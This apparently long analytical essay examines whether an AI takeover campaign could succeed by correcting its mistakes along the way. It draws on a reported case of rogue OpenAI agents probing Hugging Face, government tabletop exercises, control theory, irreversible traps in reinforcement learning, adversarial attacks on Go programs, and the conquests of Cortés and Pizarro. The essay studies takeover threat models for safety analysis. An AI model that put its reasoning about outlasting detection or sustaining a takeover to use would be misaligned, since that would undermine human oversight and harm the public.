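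OpenAI's staff thus had relevant evidence for nearly eight weeks, but needed only about a day to identify the culprit once they investigated the right thing. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, an independent researcher later found that the agents had probed Hugging Face as early as 13 May, and argued that catching this could have prevented the July breach.

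This is much closer to the version with slow institutions that misread what they see than to the probe model's immediate shutdown. It also shows that closing a route is a weak response if nobody understands why someone was using it. Still, the eventual response went well beyond the agents involved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some model work and delayed the release of Astra. The disclosure also prompted Anthropic to search its own records. An AI that tried something similar now would probably have less than eight weeks.

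### Officials in a simulated crisis

Companies can switch off their own systems, but a campaign that had spread beyond those systems would need a response from governments. Researchers have studied such responses with tabletop exercises, in which people play officials in an invented crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 participants, who played senior members of the US National Security Council. Of the 50 participants in total, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

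In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread through computer systems worldwide. The agents' motives are unknown.

The players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks quickly. They saw little prospect of doing both. They found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

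The players also doubted that the government could carry out a response once it had chosen one. They rated its ability to shut down selected systems as poor and did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first. Many thought an AI that had spread as far as the one in the second turn might be nearly impossible to stop.

Smith and colleagues' exercise provides some evidence that a mistaken attribution could delay the right response and also make it harder, by committing a government to a different course. They did not measure how quickly a government would identify an AI attacker, because the organisers told the players the answer after a week, and they did not test whether any response would have worked.

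Other exercises suggest that officials may lose time even before they argue about attribution. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with 15 to 20 senior officials each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The scenario involved criminals misusing a powerful AI model, not an AI acting for itself. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven American games about a hostile influence campaign by China, in which players also struggled to decide on attribution and a response in time.

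These players faced an unfamiliar crisis without preparation, and governments can improve on that. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* describes a further 26 games on loss of control that RAND ran between June 2025 and February 2026. AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly running their own exercises about a rogue AI that damages critical infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. Humans can therefore rehearse their side of a takeover attempt from start to finish, as often as they like, although they have to guess how the AI would act.

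## Failures that feedback cannot undo

A campaign can also fail when nobody is working against it. Closed-loop control is a cycle of observing, interpreting, choosing and acting, and if one of these steps breaks down, more feedback may not help.

| Failure | What breaks | Case |
|---|---|---|
| An irreversible step | The way back | Jumping from a height to find out whether people can fly |
| An error that gives no sign until too late | Observation | The Mars Observer probe, whose leak nobody detected |
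| Feedback that arrives too slowly | Timing | France in 1940, which learned how fast an army could cross the Ardennes once one had crossed |
| Too little power left to correct | Action | The Viking 1 orbiter, which was running out of the gas that kept it pointed the right way |
| Damage to the means of correction | The link between decision and action | The Viking 1 lander, whose antenna turned away from Earth |
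| One mistaken belief shared by every copy | Interpretation | Go programs that all misjudged the same trap |

By the end, people understood some of these failures well. The French knew where the German army was, and the Viking engineers knew what had gone wrong with both spacecraft. More intelligence would have helped them earlier, but it could do little once they had no effective action left.

### Too late and too weak

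A stronger correction can come later and still work. In an invented example, an error grows 1.5-fold at each step, as in the earlier one-number example, but the controller can reduce it by at most 1 per step. An error of 1 would grow to 1.5, and a full correction brings it down to 0.5. An error of 3 would grow to 4.5, and a full correction brings it down only to 3.5, so the error is still larger than before. At 2, a full correction only holds the error steady. An error of 2 is therefore the *point of no return*, a state from which no available action leads back to a winnable position.

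Suppose the error starts at 0.3 and the controller reacts late. After a four-step delay the error is 1.52, and four corrections reduce it to 1.28, 0.92, 0.38 and finally zero. After a five-step delay the error is 2.28, and the same controller can no longer recover, even if it knows the rule perfectly. This may not be obvious at first, because the first correction leaves an error of 2.42 instead of 3.42, but after ten full corrections the error is 18.

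The point of no return is the largest possible correction divided by (the growth factor minus 1). Making the largest correction ten times bigger raises this point from 2 to 20, but extends the longest survivable delay only from four steps to ten. Keeping the original correction limit but lowering the growth factor from 1.5 to 1.2 extends that delay to 15 steps. In this example, avoiding situations where mistakes compound quickly helps more than being able to make much larger corrections.

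Late observations cause a further problem, even for a controller with unlimited strength. Suppose it pushes back by a fixed multiple of the latest error it has measured. With fresh measurements, any multiple between 0.5 and 2.5 works. If every measurement is one step old, only multiples between 0.5 and 1 work. A push of 1.2 times the error, which worked well with fresh measurements, then produces swings that grow by about 10% a step. If the measurements are two steps old, no multiple works. Weak pushes can't contain the error's growth, and stronger ones respond to an error that has since changed and drive the system past its target.

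A controller can compensate for delayed measurements by predicting the current error from the old measurement and its own recent corrections. But the prediction comes from its world model, so a controller with delayed measurements needs a better model than one with prompt measurements. Delay therefore reduces how much feedback helps an agent with a crude model.

A system can also run out of the means to correct itself. The Viking 1 orbiter, which began circling Mars in 1976, used jets of gas to keep its antenna pointed at Earth and its solar panels at the Sun. Engineers had been watching the gas supply since late July 1980, and they switched the orbiter off that August because they expected the gas to run out before it completed another orbit, according to *Viking Orbiter 1 Mission Concluded*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A takeover attempt would use up money and people's trust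 as it made corrections, so the AI could likewise know which correction to make but no longer have the resources to make it.

### Learning when some steps are final

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that no step is irreversible. It covers only *ergodic* environments, in which an agent that acts suitably can get from any state to any other. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points out that such an environment contains no real danger, because an agent can recover from every mistake.

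Researchers make this assumption because strong guarantees fail without it. Suppose a ship's crew must choose between two channels that look identical. One leads to a harbour, where the crew earns 1 unit of reward a day for ever, and the other onto rocks, where it earns nothing. If the ship can back out, a crew that chooses wrongly loses a day or two of reward. If it can't, the crew earns on average 500 fewer units over 1,000 days than a crew that knew the right channel, and no learning method could do better. The rocks are a *trap*, a set of states from which the agent can't reach the rest. Cohen and colleagues note that agents designed to keep such losses small in ergodic environments fall into traps if there are any.

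Cohen and colleagues then consider a much weaker guarantee. An *asymptotically optimal* agent only has to end up doing as well as is possible from whatever situation it is then in. An agent permanently trapped in a bad situation still qualifies if it eventually does as well as that situation allows. Even so, they proved that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in this sense in every computable environment will, with probability 1, eventually be either destroyed or incapacitated. (A computable environment is one whose probabilities a computer could calculate to any desired precision.) "Incapacitated" here means that the agent permanently loses any real opportunity to bring about its own destruction. For an advanced agent in the real world, that would mean a severe loss of ability to act.

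The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever (the "No Heaven Assumption").

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action a few times and then gives it up for good.
2. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one so far, but in which one more try would bring maximal reward for ever.
3. In that environment, an agent that had given up would remain worse than optimal for ever, which contradicts the guarantee.
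4. The agent must therefore keep trying every computable course of action, without end, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring.
5. If one of these has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving shrinks towards zero.

If each try has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

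One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out for the rest of his life. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to test the idea by jumping.

An agent that settles for less than optimal behaviour doesn't have to keep exploring. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of the world and maximises its expected reward, is not guaranteed to become optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version that chooses between two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 at every step after that, and the agent thinks there is an even chance that the date will never come. The agent also gives the reward at each step 10% less weight than the reward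 at the step before.

At the start there is a 25% chance that the uncertain action already yields a reward, so one try raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever yield a reward is below 1%. Another try would then reduce the expected value to about 0.455 at most, so the agent stops trying and accepts that it might be missing a reward.

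An AI running a takeover campaign would be in the same position. It would need only one route that worked, could leave most of the others untested, and would act for months rather than forever. So the theorem is no reason to expect such a campaign to destroy the AI.

The theorem does show that an agent can't rely on experience alone. Before it acts, it needs another source of knowledge about which experiments never to run. A crude world model may be good enough for steering, but it has to be right about which steps are irreversible, because feedback can correct a mistake about that only after the step is taken. An agent whose model predicts traps everywhere may never try the route that would have worked.

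### Asking a mentor

Another agent's experience could supply some of this knowledge. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that never experiments on its own. It usually takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs, but it sometimes lets a mentor choose instead, more often when it expects to learn a lot. They proved that if there is a limit on how far ahead Mentee plans, it eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and its chance of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero.

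The mentor doesn't have to be an expert. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible dangers and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both its mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

Cohen and colleagues describe an earlier result by Kosoy for environments with a finite number of fully visible states. Kosoy's agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. Its total loss stays finite however long it runs, provided the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. Other researchers have built systems that ask for help when a bad result looks likely, or when the situation is unlike any they know. Most situations in a takeover campaign would be unfamiliar, so an AI that asked for help in every unfamiliar situation would be asking most of the time.

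The AI would probably struggle to find anyone to ask for advice, since nobody has run such a campaign before. People with experience of one part could warn it about that part, but they wouldn't know how the parts interact, and they might refuse to help or raise the alarm. Another copy of the AI would be willing to help, but it would know nothing that the first copy didn't.

Using human behaviour as the mentor, for instance through the written record, also poses a problem. Cohen and colleagues think that a human mentor may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise the danger. Copying people would then protect an AI only while it did the sorts of things people do. A takeover attempt would go beyond that range, and an AI that stayed within it would be safe mainly because it had not attempted a takeover.

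Also, asking for help protects Mentee only from its own experiments. When it acts on its beliefs, a confident mistake can be as irreversible as a reckless experiment. The engineers who lost the Viking 1 lander, for example, were doing maintenance, not experimenting.

### The update that silenced Viking 1

The lander reached Mars in July 1976 for a 90-day mission and was still sending pictures and weather data more than six years later. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) gives the fullest account of its loss.

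One of the lander's two radio receivers had already failed. The other was permanently connected to a steerable antenna, which a program in the lander's memory kept pointed at Earth. The lander now depended on this program both to send and to receive.

The engineers had prepared for the second receiver to fail too. In January 1982 they sent the lander a program that would make it transmit by itself if eight scheduled contacts in a row passed without a signal from Earth. But this safeguard also depended on the antenna pointing the right way.

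The batteries were wearing out. Experts advised discharging them to a known voltage instead of for a fixed time, and on 19 November 1982 the engineers sent new instructions. They never received the reply they expected, because the instructions had overwritten the antenna's pointing data.

The engineers first suspected that low battery voltage had tripped a switch, and it took them about a week to discover what the update had overwritten. They then used an old simulation program to work out where the antenna would point if it treated battery settings as directions. It would face Earth only by chance, at certain times on certain days. Their signal should have been strong enough to get through even if the antenna pointed somewhat away from Earth.

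During the rescue attempt, controllers left a required sequence out of three sets of commands and took a week to notice. In a later session, the transmitter kept failing and sent only 36 of 60 planned commands. The engineers eventually wanted to send 30 commands every 20 minutes, but operators took two minutes to load each one by hand, so the team had new software written.

In February 1983 controllers tried restarting Viking Lander 1's computer, switching to a spare transmitter, and driving the antenna to the end of its range to realign it. They heard nothing, and the project gave up in March. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) mentions one last plan to listen on 5 May, in case the lander started transmitting by itself.

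The engineers had months to work, plenty of expertise and probably the right diagnosis, but they could only send repairs through the antenna they had turned away. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares a probe's ability to receive software updates to the wings of an aeroplane, which keep it in the air even though it still has weight. The lander was always physically out of reach, and the updates compensated for this only while they worked.

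The earlier failure of the first receiver also helped make a later slip fatal. That failure had looked recoverable because the mission went on, but with the receiver working, the engineers could probably have reached the lander through its other antenna.

The retry formula uses a fixed value for the share of failures that are fatal, but in a real campaign that share would probably rise as the AI used up its backups. If it rose from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 for the last ten of the 20 stages, the coin-flipping AI's chance of success would fall from 82% to 35%.

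To correct its mistakes, an AI would rely on its own reasoning as well as its access to information and its ability to act. If it retrained or edited itself during a campaign, it would take the same kind of risk as the Viking engineers, because it would be changing the system it needed to notice and undo a bad change. A saved earlier version would help only if something that still worked could detect the need for it and load it.

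### Sure of winning

An AI with many copies of itself might expect one copy to catch what another missed. The board game Go gives some reason to doubt this. Players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, plays at a superhuman level. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program purely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

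The attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could consult that copy's neural network when choosing its moves. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which it then surrounded and captured. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It was not good at Go in general, and even amateurs could beat it.

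Unlike the engineers of the Mars Observer, KataGo had complete feedback after every move, because nothing on a Go board is hidden. But it evaluated its position wrongly. Its estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of a typical game, and often changed only one move before it lost the ring of stones.

More computation helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when Wang and colleagues let it run 10 million steps of search per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attacker's strategy from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot over 90% of the time without a computer's help. Other people have used the strategy to beat several other leading programs.

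In *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggests that the network had learned a shortcut for judging positions that works in more than 99.9% of cases, so training seldom exposed the flaw. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspect that *self-play*, in which a program learns by playing against itself, is responsible. Two players with the same blind spot may never discover it, because neither attacks it.

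Copies of an AI that checked each other's plans could have the same problem. Suppose each of ten reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a flaw. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about one time in ten million, but if they are copies that miss it because of a shared belief, all ten will miss it 20% of the time.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already begun starting a small fraction of its training games from positions with such rings. For the second, Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of training, each against an attacker adapted to its latest version. For the third, they trained a new program built on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

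| Defence | Games lost to earlier attacks | Games lost to a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | None to the original attacker | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adapting attackers | A few percent | 42% |
| Transformer network | 2.5% to the original attacker | 78% |

The last column shows results when the defended program searched extensively. The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, beat the nine-round version in 81% of games when that version searched little, but in only 4% when it searched eight times as much.

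Most of the successful attacks were still versions of the ring. KataGo's developer says in *Beyond the Board* that this includes the attack on the transformer. The variants look much alike to a human player, who can learn to avoid them all from a simple explanation. The programs seem to have learned about particular rings without learning the general idea. An AI could likewise fix only the latest instance of a mistake and believe it had fixed the cause.

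A later design did better against an existing attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined both types of network so that the program could take in the whole board more easily. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues' attacker, this cut the attack's chance of success from 70% to 24%. But existing attacks are the easier test, as the table shows, and we can't infer from this result how the program would do against an attacker trained specifically to beat it. These defences have made the weakness harder to exploit but haven't removed it.

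KataGo is in some ways a poor model for an AI attempting a takeover, because its network stays fixed while it plays, so it can lose to the same trick repeatedly without learning from it. An AI that could reason about a defeat would probably suspect the trick the next time. Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating a program while attackers are still probing it, but both approaches only help an AI that survives the first defeat.

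The attackers' main advantage was unlimited practice against a fixed copy of their opponent. An AI's developers could have the same advantage, since they can usually run copies of the model and look for its blind spots before it acts. But their tests would have to resemble a real takeover attempt closely enough to reveal the mistaken belief, and such an attempt is much harder to simulate than a game of Go.

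## What conquests and coups show

Nobody has seen an AI attempt a takeover, but historians know a good deal about people's many attempts to seize countries. Some of the most famous began with a small force that knew little about the place it was invading. These cases offer a rough test of whether a campaign can start with a crude world model and correct it along the way.

### Three small forces

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) bases an argument about AI on three campaigns of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could control the trade passing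 through them.

Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it has a tiny fraction of the world's resources, only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning, and very little information at the start. The invaders even quarrelled among themselves throughout. Kokotajlo took this to suggest that a takeover by a fairly weak AI is less implausible than people often assume, but said it proves nothing about AI.

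Weapons alone don't seem to explain the victories. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left, even though they would have known the country far better than his men did. Kokotajlo guesses that the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience.

The essay makes Afonso's campaign look smoother than it was by saying he had completed his plan by 1513. He took Goa early in 1510, lost it within months and took it again that November. His attack on Aden failed in 1513, and he secured Hormuz only in 1515. This record is better evidence for mid-course correction than an unbroken run of victories would be. When an enemy drove Afonso out of a port, he could usually withdraw to his ships, wait for reinforcements and come back.

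### Cortés's narrow escapes

Cortés made his first serious mistake at Tlaxcala, a confederacy the Aztecs had surrounded but not conquered. According to HistoryNet, he had drawn the wrong lessons from his early successes. He had beaten a Maya army without realising that it was mostly conscripts, and he underestimated the Aztecs because they had avoided battle, though they had done so on their king's orders. He reached Tlaxcala around the start of September 1519 with about 300 Spaniards, attacked a small party of its soldiers and followed them into an ambush.

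Both sides then adapted quickly. Cortés had half his men reload while the best shots fired, which kept the Tlaxcaltecs too far away to use their weapons well. The Tlaxcaltecs switched to attacking at night, when the Spaniards couldn't see far enough to benefit from their longer range. Before long, 50 of the 300 Spaniards were dead, most of the rest were wounded, and many wanted to return to the coast. HistoryNet estimates that the expedition's porters could have carried enough ammunition for only seven to twelve hours of hard fighting.

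Cortés survived because Tlaxcala's council decided to stop fighting him. In HistoryNet's account, two of its rulers were competing for power, the Aztecs were gradually wearing down the confederacy, and the Tlaxcaltecs had noticed that Spanish weapons could break up an enemy line and let Tlaxcaltec soldiers through. *Burying the White Gods* (Townsend, 2003) gives more weight to fear. Cortés wrote that he had burnt more than ten villages, and Tlaxcala could not protect the people in them. On either account, Cortés could recover from the failure because the Tlaxcaltecs, who could have made it fatal, chose an alliance instead. *Native conquistadors* (Carballo, 2021) describes how they then supplied tens of thousands of warriors, local knowledge and a safe refuge.

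Cortés reached Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in November 1519. Kokotajlo follows the traditional story, in which he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him. Townsend finds this hard to believe, because about 500 Spaniards were living in a city of a quarter of a million people and depended on their hosts for food and on one translator for news. Cortés also had legal reasons for telling the king of Spain that Moctezuma had submitted early. Townsend thinks he probably seized Moctezuma only in April 1520. For the five months before that, he would have been an honoured guest who consulted mapmakers and sent men to look at nearby towns, and he could have kept observing only as long as his hosts tolerated it.

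In April 1520 a larger Spanish force landed on the coast to arrest Cortés, who had launched his expedition without permission from the governor of Cuba. He marched to meet it, defeated its commander, Pánfilo de Narváez, and came out stronger because most of the soldiers sent against him were willing to join him. But while he was away, the Spaniards he had left in the capital massacred people at a religious festival, and the city turned against them.

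Kokotajlo places Cortés's return to the capital in July, but he was back by late June and fled on the night of June 30. The city stood on an island, and its people, the Mexica, could trap an enemy there by raising the bridges on the causeways. Cortés had foreseen this and had a portable bridge built. Fitch (2004) writes in *The Reconquest of Mexico* that the Mexica captured it, which left those at the back with no way out. Townsend puts the losses at 400 to 600 Spaniards and at least 1,000 Tlaxcaltecs.

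This was the worst failure of the campaign, but several things kept it from ending the campaign. An Aztec army caught up with the survivors a week later but lost the battle. The Mexica then assumed that the Spaniards had gone for good and began rebuilding their city. Tlaxcala took the survivors in when it could have killed them. Seven ships with men and supplies arrived in mid-1520 and three more early in 1521. Townsend considers the ships more important than any weapons or horses Cortés had with him, because they could keep bringing reinforcements from places that the Mexica could not reach.

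Cortés used the time to end his dependence on the causeways, which had nearly destroyed him. He had thirteen small warships built in pieces at Tlaxcala and carried overland to the lake around the city. He also built forts along the road to the sea. In April 1521 he counted 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and some 700 foot soldiers, which roughly agrees with Kokotajlo's figure of 1,000 Spaniards. He also had somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors on his side.

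The "final assault" in Kokotajlo's summary was a siege that lasted from late May to 13 August. According to Fitch, the Spaniards fought their way along the causeways by day, fell back at night and had to start again the next morning. Their horses were of little use in streets where the Mexica could throw spears from the rooftops. Cortés eventually gave up trying to capture the city intact. He cut off its food and water and demolished it.

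Even then, one defeat nearly undid the alliance. The Mexica captured at least forty Spaniards, and many of the local allies left. The usual explanation for their return is that Mexica priests had promised a victory within eight days that did not come. Townsend points out that in Cortés's own account, the allies came back just after another ship had brought gunpowder and crossbows.

Cortés repeatedly learned from feedback what to change, but he depended on other people to stay in a position to change it. In *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero. The Posthumous Faces of Hernando Cortés*, Restall (2016) calls the image of Cortés in control of events absurd. About two-thirds of the Spanish invaders died, and Restall suggests that Cortés's greatest accomplishment may have been staying alive.

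A hypothetical campaign that faces five crises, with a 70% chance of surviving each, has a 17% chance of surviving all five. Someone who studied only the campaigns that survived would find five recoveries in every case and might conclude that such campaigns usually recover.

### The defenders were learning too

The Mexica also had plenty of feedback. Moctezuma had posted lookouts on the coast after the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517. When Cortés landed, court painters recorded his men, horses and boats, and messengers reported on his march from every town. During the war, the Mexica made extra-long spears to use against horsemen, steered their canoes in zigzags to avoid gunfire, and lured two Spanish boats into shallow water. When they captured a cannon they couldn't use, they sank it in the lake to keep the Spaniards from using it again.

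None of this was enough. The Mexica learned mostly by losing battles on their own territory, and they could not bring in replacements from overseas for what they lost. Moctezuma had understood part of the problem before the war began, but he had no good options. In Townsend's reading, he let the Spaniards into the city because he knew they won battles on open ground, and a costly fight near the capital would have made him look weak and encouraged his subjects to rebel.

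Townsend argues that the Spaniards came close to disaster more than once, but also that a European conquest was inevitable, because another expedition would soon have followed if Cortés had failed. Both claims can be true, since Europe could lose an expedition and send another, while Cortés, like an AI attempting a takeover, had only one campaign.

### What the invaders had practised

Cortés knew very little about Mexico but a lot about conquest. He had lived in the Caribbean since 1504 and had taken part in the conquest of Cuba. Spaniards before him had conquered the Canary Islands, which a book reviewed in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) describes as a place for experiments in conquest and colonisation. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports since 1415, nearly a century before Afonso's campaigns.

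Kokotajlo attributes much of the invaders' success to this experience, and to the fact that the people they attacked had never faced such an invasion. *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, a follow-up Kokotajlo wrote after reading a long history of both conquests, adds that Pizarro interviewed Cortés beforehand, while the Incas had heard nothing about the fall of the Aztecs, and their emperor's followers walked unarmed into Pizarro's ambush.

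Pizarro had also made two voyages of his own. The first set out in 1524 and turned back because of hunger and fighting. On the second, from 1526 to 1528, his pilot met a trading raft carrying gold, silver and fine cloth. Pizarro then reached the Inca town of Tumbes and brought back boys to train as interpreters. The famous campaign was his third try. The earlier failures did not ruin his chances because they happened at the edges of the empire, where they did not provoke the Incas into preparing for his return. An AI could rehearse like this only if its early failures attracted equally little attention.

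It is hard to find a decisive correction in Mexico that relied only on what Cortés learned there. He discovered that he needed boats on the lake, but he already had a shipbuilder with him. He also learned which cities hated the Aztecs, but turning enemies against each other was an old European practice, as was taking rulers hostage. What he learned in Mexico mostly helped him decide which practised skills to use and when.

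This limits what the conquests can show about an AI that has never practised. Kokotajlo concedes that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, and suggests that greater intelligence might give it the same advantage. That may be true, but the cases of Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso can't confirm it, because all three had experience. A very clever novice who conquered an empire would be a better precedent.

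### Disease, allies and the size of the advantage

Critics of the essay objected that Kokotajlo had largely ignored disease. Europeans brought smallpox to the Americas, where people had no immunity, and it killed Moctezuma's successor during the war in Mexico. In Peru, an epidemic killed the Inca emperor before Pizarro's campaign, and the resulting civil war had only just ended when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo added a caveat in response, saying that small forces can do this "In times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew it after reading three long history books.

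There are good arguments for withdrawing it. Disease did not help Afonso. Smallpox killed Cortés's local allies as well as his enemies, and it arrived after he had allied with Tlaxcala. Townsend also doubts that disease decided the war in Mexico. Kokotajlo added that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90%, they would still have been vastly stronger than the invaders. The critics answered that losing so many people not only shrinks an army but also destroys the chain of command and leaves survivors fighting over who rules.

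Kokotajlo's follow-up gave Cortés more than a 10% chance, and possibly more than 50%, of winning without disease, but one of the reasons is weaker than it looks. Kokotajlo said that Cortés had ruled Mexico for months before smallpox arrived, which is false if Townsend is right about the date of Moctezuma's arrest. Kokotajlo's main source for this claim was the nineteenth-century historian William Prescott, and much recent scholarship is meant to correct Prescott's account of the conquest as the work of a few bold Spaniards.

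According to Dyck, recent historians ask how so many different groups came to fight on the same side, each for its own reasons. They think it is misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated huge empires. Restall now regards even the phrase "native allies" as too centred on the Spaniards, since local leaders often initiated the alliances. HistoryNet calls the conquest a Tlaxcaltec victory for which the Spaniards took the credit, and estimates that Spaniards never made up more than 1% of the final army.

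I think the allies weaken the essay's claim about small forces more than the argument over disease does. A force of 900 with 100,000 allies is not small, and it can survive mistakes more easily. But the allies don't explain everything, since the Spaniards ended up ruling them. A reader of Kokotajlo's follow-up objected that Spain controlled most people in the region only much later. Kokotajlo replied that what matters is when the defenders passed the point of no return, losing their last realistic chance to drive the invaders out, and that this may have happened long before they felt the effects.

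Historians also disagree about how large the Spaniards' technological advantage was. Kokotajlo calls it modest, and several of the writers Dyck reviews play it down. Townsend thinks it was huge. On open ground the Spaniards were nearly invincible, and in the campaign that followed their flight they fought for several weeks before one of them died of his wounds. If Townsend is right, the conquest of Mexico is weaker evidence of what an AI could do with a small advantage.

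### Experienced leaders who failed

Kokotajlo denies having picked unusual cases. He argues that three such conquerors from one small part of Europe can't be a coincidence and that there were few failed attempts on great empires. But *Extending Conquest History* (Vergara and Quiroz, 2024) observes that scholars have concentrated on a few famous men and on the centres of the Aztec and Inca empires. Elsewhere, leaders with similar experience failed.

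| Expedition | Leader's earlier experience | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pánfilo de Narváez in Florida, 1528 | The conquest of Cuba, and his defeat by Cortés in Mexico | About 300 men marched inland; four survivors eventually reached Mexico |
| Pedro de Alvarado in the northern Inca empire, 1534–35 | The conquests of Mexico and Guatemala | Many died crossing the Andes, and a rival had already founded a Spanish city at Quito |
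| Hernando de Soto in south-eastern North America, 1539–43 | The conquest of Peru | De Soto and about half of his 600 or so men died, and the rest left empty-handed |

Narváez separated from his ships soon after landing and never found them again, because neither party could locate the harbour where they had arranged to meet. His men soon learned that the region had far less gold and food than they had hoped, and that its archers were dangerous, but by the time they acted on this they had no ships to leave in. They built boats from what they had with them, and storms wrecked most of these along the Gulf coast. Cortés had destroyed his own ships, but he kept a base on the coast where new ones could find him.

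Alvarado learned too late that other Spaniards had reached his destination first, when he had already taken his men through the snow. He negotiated with them and went back to Guatemala.

De Soto had more than enough evidence that his plan was failing, but he kept to it. He spent three years marching through what is now the southern United States without finding another empire like the one in Peru. In 1540, after a battle that destroyed much of his equipment, he learned that supply ships were waiting on the coast. He hid this from his men, apparently because he feared they would desert, and led them inland again. His experience in Peru may have made matters worse. There, capturing one ruler had given the Spaniards power over an empire. De Soto now captured chief after chief, but each controlled only a limited territory, so he had to start again with the next one.

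De Soto also won most of his battles, and Townsend lists his fighting in Alabama among European victories. A campaign can succeed at many of its steps and still have no way to reach its goal. A society without a single centre of power might be similarly difficult for an AI to take over, since success in one place would help little in the next.

The conquests show that a poorly informed force can recover from serious mistakes and win, but not that it usually will. Nobody has a complete list of expeditions from which to calculate a success rate, and even a low rate would produce some famous conquests. For example, if ten expeditions each had an independent 20% chance of success, there would be a 62% chance that at least two succeeded.

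### Coups are fast, and insurgencies are slow

Modern attempts to seize power give better statistics. In a coup, part of a country's own elite or armed forces tries to take over the government, and the outcome is usually clear within hours or days. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least a week. About half therefore succeeded with very little time for correction.

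The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains in *Seizing Power* (2014) why a coup leaves so little room for mistakes. He treats it as a coordination problem among officers. Most of them want to avoid fighting each other and to be on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Once most of them expect one side to win, they support it, and the expectation comes true. A small setback can therefore make a coup fail if it makes the plotters look likely to lose. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed in three days even though the defence minister, interior minister and head of the KGB all backed it.

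Coup plotters have one great advantage over Cortés in that they know the institution they are trying to control. They have spent their careers in it and have to predict their colleagues' behaviour for only a few days. Singh found that attempts led by senior commanders succeeded much more often than those led from the lower ranks. The success rate of one half also leaves out plots that the authorities discovered early or the plotters abandoned. It would be a poor estimate of how often an outsider with a crude world model would succeed.

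Insurgents have far more time than coup plotters to correct their mistakes. The RAND study *How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki, 2010) examined 89 insurgencies and found that they lasted about ten years on average. Of the 73 that had ended, governments had won 28, insurgents had won 26, and 19 had mixed outcomes. Insurgents thus won outright 36% of the time, less often than coup plotters did.

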